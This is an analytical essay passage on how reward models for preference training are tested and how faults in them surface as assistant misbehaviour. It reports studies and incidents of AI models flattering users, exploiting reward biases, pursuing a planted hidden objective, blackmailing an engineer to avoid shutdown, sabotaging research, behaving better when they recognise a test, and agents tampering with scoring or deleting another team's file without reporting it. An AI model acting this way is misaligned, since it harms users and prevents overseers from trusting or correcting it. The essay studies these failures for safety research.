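Accuracy registers a change only when a ranking flips. If some alteration lowers a model's confidence in the better response from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same, although a slightly larger change would have reversed the verdict. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for such losses of confidence. They use ten alterations, five to prompts and five to responses, and proceed as follows for each one:

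1. For every item, they compute the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to the better response, before and after the alteration, and subtract the second from the first.
2. They divide the average of these differences by their standard deviation, which gives the size of the effect.
3. They test whether chance could explain the result. If the alteration had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they flip the signs at random many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. If that happens 4 times in 999 rounds, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$.
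4. Because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, they adjust the threshold for significance.

They count a weakness only if the effect is both significant and larger than a limit that the user chooses.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 models on the chat items of RM-Bench and concluded that 21 of them failed. Altering the responses hurt performance far more than altering the prompts, as LeVine and colleagues had found with a single model. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the responses hurt it most. Results were much better on mathematics and code, where the wording of an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct.

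One drawback is that the audit depends on the scale of the scores, which affects a model's stated confidence but not its rankings.

To test whether the audit predicts how well trained policies perform, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with few weaknesses and five with many. They trained two policies against each, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and responses, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The more weaknesses a reward model had, the worse the policy trained under altered conditions did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing only models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. The comparison also measures only how well a policy withstands the alterations, so a reward model that produced two equally bad policies would look robust.

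The table brings together results for five reward models. The third column shows how often each model agreed with the judge in Luo and colleagues' competition, and the last shows how many alterations significantly lowered the model's confidence on chat.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP, best of four | Agreement on disputed items | Weaknesses in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 46.6% | 24.9% | 6 of 10 |
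| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 49.2% | 37.6% | 2 of 10 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | – | 91.6% | 0 of 10 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 45.3% | 49.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 8 of 10 |

The Gemma model ranks above the RewardBench 2 leader in both the competition and the audit, even though the two use different items and methods. RMGAP's ranking is closer to that of RewardBench 2, with the two newer Skywork models first. Five models are too few for firm conclusions, but they are enough to show that these tests don't all measure one general quality. A developer who picks the top model on one test could therefore get a model that does poorly on another.

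### Is accuracy the wrong target?

A more basic objection applies to every test that counts correct rankings. A policy in reinforcement learning learns from differences between the scores of its own responses. If the scores are nearly equal, it has little to learn from, even if their order is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this precise with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses $y$ that policy $\pi$ writes to prompt $x$:

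$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. One reward model scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is about 0.00007. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0. It ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly, but it scores the best response well above the others, and the variance of its scores is 0.67, ten thousand times as large.

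Rescaling the first model's scores can't always fix their low variance on this policy's responses. The model may give those responses similar scores and use the rest of its range for brilliant or nonsensical responses that the policy never writes, so that its scores have a normal spread overall. The same reward model would have a high variance with a policy that did write such responses. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another.

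Razin and colleagues prove that the time the policy needs to raise its average true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance at the start of training. Low variance flattens the slope that training follows, and the slope can't steepen quickly. In the example, the minimum time is about 22 times longer with the first reward model. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. That proof assumes that the policy is simplified to have a separate adjustable number for each response, and that the slope is calculated exactly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward model with a higher variance sometimes led to better performance than training on the true reward.

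The theorems are about how quickly a policy moves, and it can move quickly in the wrong direction. A reward model with high variance that ranks outputs badly is likely to cause overoptimisation. Razin and colleagues accept this and argue that a reward model needs accuracy as well as variance.

Direct evidence on whether accuracy predicts training results is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. The same project also produced the best evidence that accuracy is predictive. Its team had each reward model choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a separate Llama policy on each model's choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies, according to LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*. LMArena's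 *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted its policy's popularity better than the other measures tested, including one of how well its scores separate the things it judges.

Differences in method help reconcile these results. In LMArena's experiment, the reward model just chose between finished responses, so only the order of its scores mattered. The argument about variance concerns methods such as PPO, in which the gaps between scores also matter. The two findings about accuracy also come from different comparisons. RewardBench largely reuses items from existing tests, while LMArena measured accuracy on the kind of human choices that later decided the result.

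In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) also found evidence in favour of measuring what a reward model represents internally. Their benchmark, MRMBench, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a small classifier to predict six qualities from its final internal state: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained ten reward models and used each to train the same policy with PPO. For every quality, the classifier's accuracy correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8.

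That is much better than what Malik and colleagues found for PPO. But the ten models differed only in the size of their Llama base and the number of comparisons they were trained on (50,000 to 400,000), so almost any measure that improves with data would correlate with the outcome. A classifier can also find information in a reward model's internal state that doesn't affect the score, so the internal state could encode that an answer is incorrect while the model still rewards it.

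### What a test has to hold fixed

The successful predictions all kept some conditions the same. Malik and colleagues predicted best-of-n results for one policy, where the reward models ranked responses just as they did in the benchmark. LMArena's measure came from the same kind of human judgement as the outcome it predicted. Wang and colleagues kept the policy, the prompts and the training method the same and changed only the reward model. Prediction failed when the starting model or the prompts changed between the reward model's training and its use.

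A test meant to predict how a reward model will perform in use should therefore take its responses from the policy that the developer will train or select from, since the reward model will only have to score that policy's responses. The prompts should come from the target setting, and the labels from the people whose preferences count there. What the test measures should also depend on how the reward model will be used. For best-of-n, the share of prompts on which the reward model picks a good response is close to what the developer needs to know. For reinforcement learning, the developer also needs to know how widely the scores spread over the policy's own responses, and has to repeat the test as the policy changes.

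A small test of this kind can reject a bad reward model but is far too imprecise to choose between two good ones. With 200 labelled comparisons, a measured accuracy of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Labelling the pairs on which the two good models disagree, as in Luo and colleagues' competition, would separate them with less effort, but accuracy on those pairs does not estimate accuracy in general.

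None of the benchmarks covers a change of preferences that the prompts don't reveal, such as the new chief executive's. Only comparisons she has made since her promotion could test for that, and the developer can't use the same comparisons for both testing and training.

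## What tests of whole assistants show about preference training

Developers and outside groups also run alignment evaluations on the finished assistant. They put it in situations where it could flatter, deceive, cheat or do harm, and count how often it does. If training with a faulty preference model has made an assistant flatter people, these tests can detect this even if the testers have no access to the preference model.

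Such a test can't show where the flattery came from. An assistant's behaviour also depends on its pretraining text, the example answers it learned to imitate, the prompts in its reinforcement learning, any other reward signals, and the standing instructions in each conversation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed.

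A policy can also behave well under a badly biased reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines policies trained against graders biased towards features such as self-praise or a certain tone. In almost every run, once a policy began to exploit the bias, the favoured behaviour became at least 40 per cent more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was a bias towards a rigid format. The researchers suspect that the small policy found this format hard to write, since it succeeded only 66 per cent of the time but had little trouble with the other patterns. A more capable policy trained on the same reward might therefore behave much worse.

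### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

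Changing how reward models are weighted can reverse what a policy learns, even if every reward model stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.56. If it has 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.60. Testing each reward model separately would give the same results before and after the change.

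Before launch, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of tasks, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. However, their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

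The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. The metrics OpenAI lists for such trials include thumbs ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. A model that had learned to collect thumbs up would do well on that metric even if its answers had not improved. Flattery can also raise the side-by-side preferences and usage that the trials measure.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the behaviour was not acceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it was concerned about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, among other things.

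*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This fits the later account but leaves two different faults possible. The thumbs signal may have predicted users' immediate reactions correctly, in which case it generalised well and the mistake was making those reactions a goal. Or it may have learned that agreeable answers often get a thumbs up, and then overrated answers far more agreeable than any in its data, which would be overoptimisation. Either fault would produce a flattering assistant, and OpenAI's accounts don't contain the evidence to decide between them.

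After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider a trial phase for volunteers. A sycophancy test would probably have stopped this update, but it wouldn't detect a failure nobody has thought of. OpenAI accepts that its evaluations will always miss some problems.

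### Biases that training never rewarded

An assistant's bad habit may have no matching bias in the reward model, so looking for one may not reveal where the habit came from. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on documents that described 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and left the rest out of this training.

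To measure generalisation, the researchers gave the model prompts where it could exploit the held-back errors. It did exploit them, although no training had rewarded those behaviours. The model had apparently learned a general habit of doing whatever it had read that reward models score highly. An investigator who searched the training rewards for the cause of a held-back behaviour would not have found it there.

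The researchers deliberately planted the knowledge, so the experiment shows that such generalisation is possible but does not measure how often it happens in ordinary training. Some of the same information does appear in ordinary pretraining text, though, because papers about reward models' real biases are public.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, but the result fits the argument that it is hard to infer the causes of a model's behaviour from the behaviour alone.

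### Training on cases like the test

A developer who finds a failure in a model can train it on more cases like that one. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and which training would stop it.

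Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the harmful action, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the harmful action refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
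| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data look least like the tests, because the assistant only talks about a user's dilemma, instead of facing its own and being able to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice had as much effect as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

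The more important difference was in a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best overall. Other broad training also transferred. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

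Training a model on a test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5's good test results may partly reflect an ability to recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activations. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from zero to about 8 per cent.

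Kutasov and colleagues selected the test-like training responses using either a language model told to reject harmful actions or the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training. The preference model's selection worked even worse than the selection that left the rate at 15 per cent. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for this setting. Almost all of the alignment data in Claude 4's training were ordinary chats, without the tools that let an assistant act, so this looks like a failure under a change of prompts. But the comparison favoured the language model, which was told exactly what to look for.

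The researchers considered three causes of the original failure: alignment training that rewarded harmful behaviour by mistake, a bad side effect of training for other abilities, and gaps in alignment training that let the model revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation because better data and better stories helped, and because further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour instead of bringing it back.

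That evidence is stronger against faulty alignment rewards as the cause than against side effects of other training. The further reinforcement learning used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show what training on other tasks, such as programming, would do. A successful remedy also doesn't identify the cause, since good stories could offset a bad habit wherever it came from.

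Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, at the end of 2026, Anthropic's alignment training still "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team now spends much of its effort examining the model's internals to find the root causes of misbehaviour. The model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable for finding these causes, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

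However, a fix tuned to a test sometimes works beyond that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and refine those methods against public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This may be an easier kind of transfer than Kutasov and colleagues were hoping for, which was that training on one kind of dilemma would improve conduct in general. Each of the agents' methods targeted one well-defined failure and was tuned on several benchmarks together.

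This evidence concerns alignment training as a whole. Most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments changed the texts a model imitates, and Lindsey's assessment covers every method of shaping Claude's character. A preference model could generalise well while the policy trained with it generalises poorly, or the reverse.

### Cheating at ordinary tasks

Outside tests make it possible to compare developers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared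 storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Frequent cheating is therefore avoidable, and cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same developer.

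These figures are averages over the 25 scenarios. A model would score 8.0 per cent if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8 per cent of runs in each scenario. The first pattern would suggest a failure tied to particular situations, and the second a weak general tendency. A developer would need the results for each scenario to tell them apart.

Even those wouldn't show which training caused the cheating. Developers also train agents with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and an agent can learn to cheat from a badly written check without any preference model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Astra also differ in pretraining, data and much else, so the gap between them doesn't measure the difference between their reward models.

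### Changing only the reward model

To attribute a failure to a reward model, researchers have to replace the reward model and keep everything else the same. For the GPT-4o update, the experiment might go as follows:

1. Make two versions of the reward, one with the thumbs signal and one without, and keep the relative weights of all the other signals the same.
2. Train copies of one starting policy against each version, using the same prompts and algorithm and several random seeds.
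3. Compare the policies after equal amounts of training, and again at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. A reward with more widely spread scores can move a policy faster, so one policy may flatter more only because it has moved further.
4. Test all the policies, including the starting one, in situations absent from both policy and reward training, with judges who play no part in either reward.

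Suppose the starting policy flatters users in 10 per cent of the test situations, and training raises this to 30 per cent with the thumbs signal but to 12 per cent without it. The signal then accounts for 18 of the 20 added points. If both versions instead reach 30 per cent, the cause is something they share, which could be the prompts, the algorithm or an error common to both rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to share errors, so a developer should include at least one reward model built on a different base before ruling the reward out.

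A clear difference would show that the thumbs signal caused the flattery, but not whether the signal had measured users' preferences inaccurately. To find out, the developer could show users pairs of candid and flattering answers from the trained policies and compare the users' choices with the signal's scores. If users also choose flattery, the signal was accurate and the problem was OpenAI's goal. Asking the same users again some weeks later would show whether they still approve.

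Parts of this experiment have been done. Wang and colleagues varied only the reward model in their PPO runs for MRMBench, but they measured ordinary win rates, not behaviour in unfamiliar situations. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) does test unfamiliar situations. In that study, some models were trained on mathematics questions where an option's position was a useful shortcut, and control models were trained on an unbiased version. Several of the biased models then chose option A unusually often on general-knowledge questions. On one question with a harmful option and an honest one, swapping their positions changed the biased model's rate of choosing the harmful option by about 84 percentage points, while the controls barely changed. The controls show that the biased training caused this. But the 84-point figure comes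 from a single question, and the shortcut came from the order of the options, not from a preference model.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers recorded how a policy exploited a preference reward model, trained a new reward model on those examples, and then trained a policy against the new model. The two reward models had similar average accuracy on the test set. The policy also exploited the new model, but mostly in different ways, which suggests that many of the exploits depended on the particular reward model. Repeating the policy training with the original reward model would help show how much the exploits vary by chance.

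The GPT-4o update would be harder to analyse than any of these, because OpenAI combined several changes. Suppose a candid answer originally scored 5 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cut that lead by 2. The candid answer would still lead after any one or two of the changes, but the flattering answer would lead by 1 after all three. Removing any one change would then stop the flattery. If OpenAI removed only the thumbs signal, it would correctly conclude that the flattery depended on that signal, but it would not learn that the flattery depended just as much on each of the other two changes. To learn that, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight combinations of the three changes.
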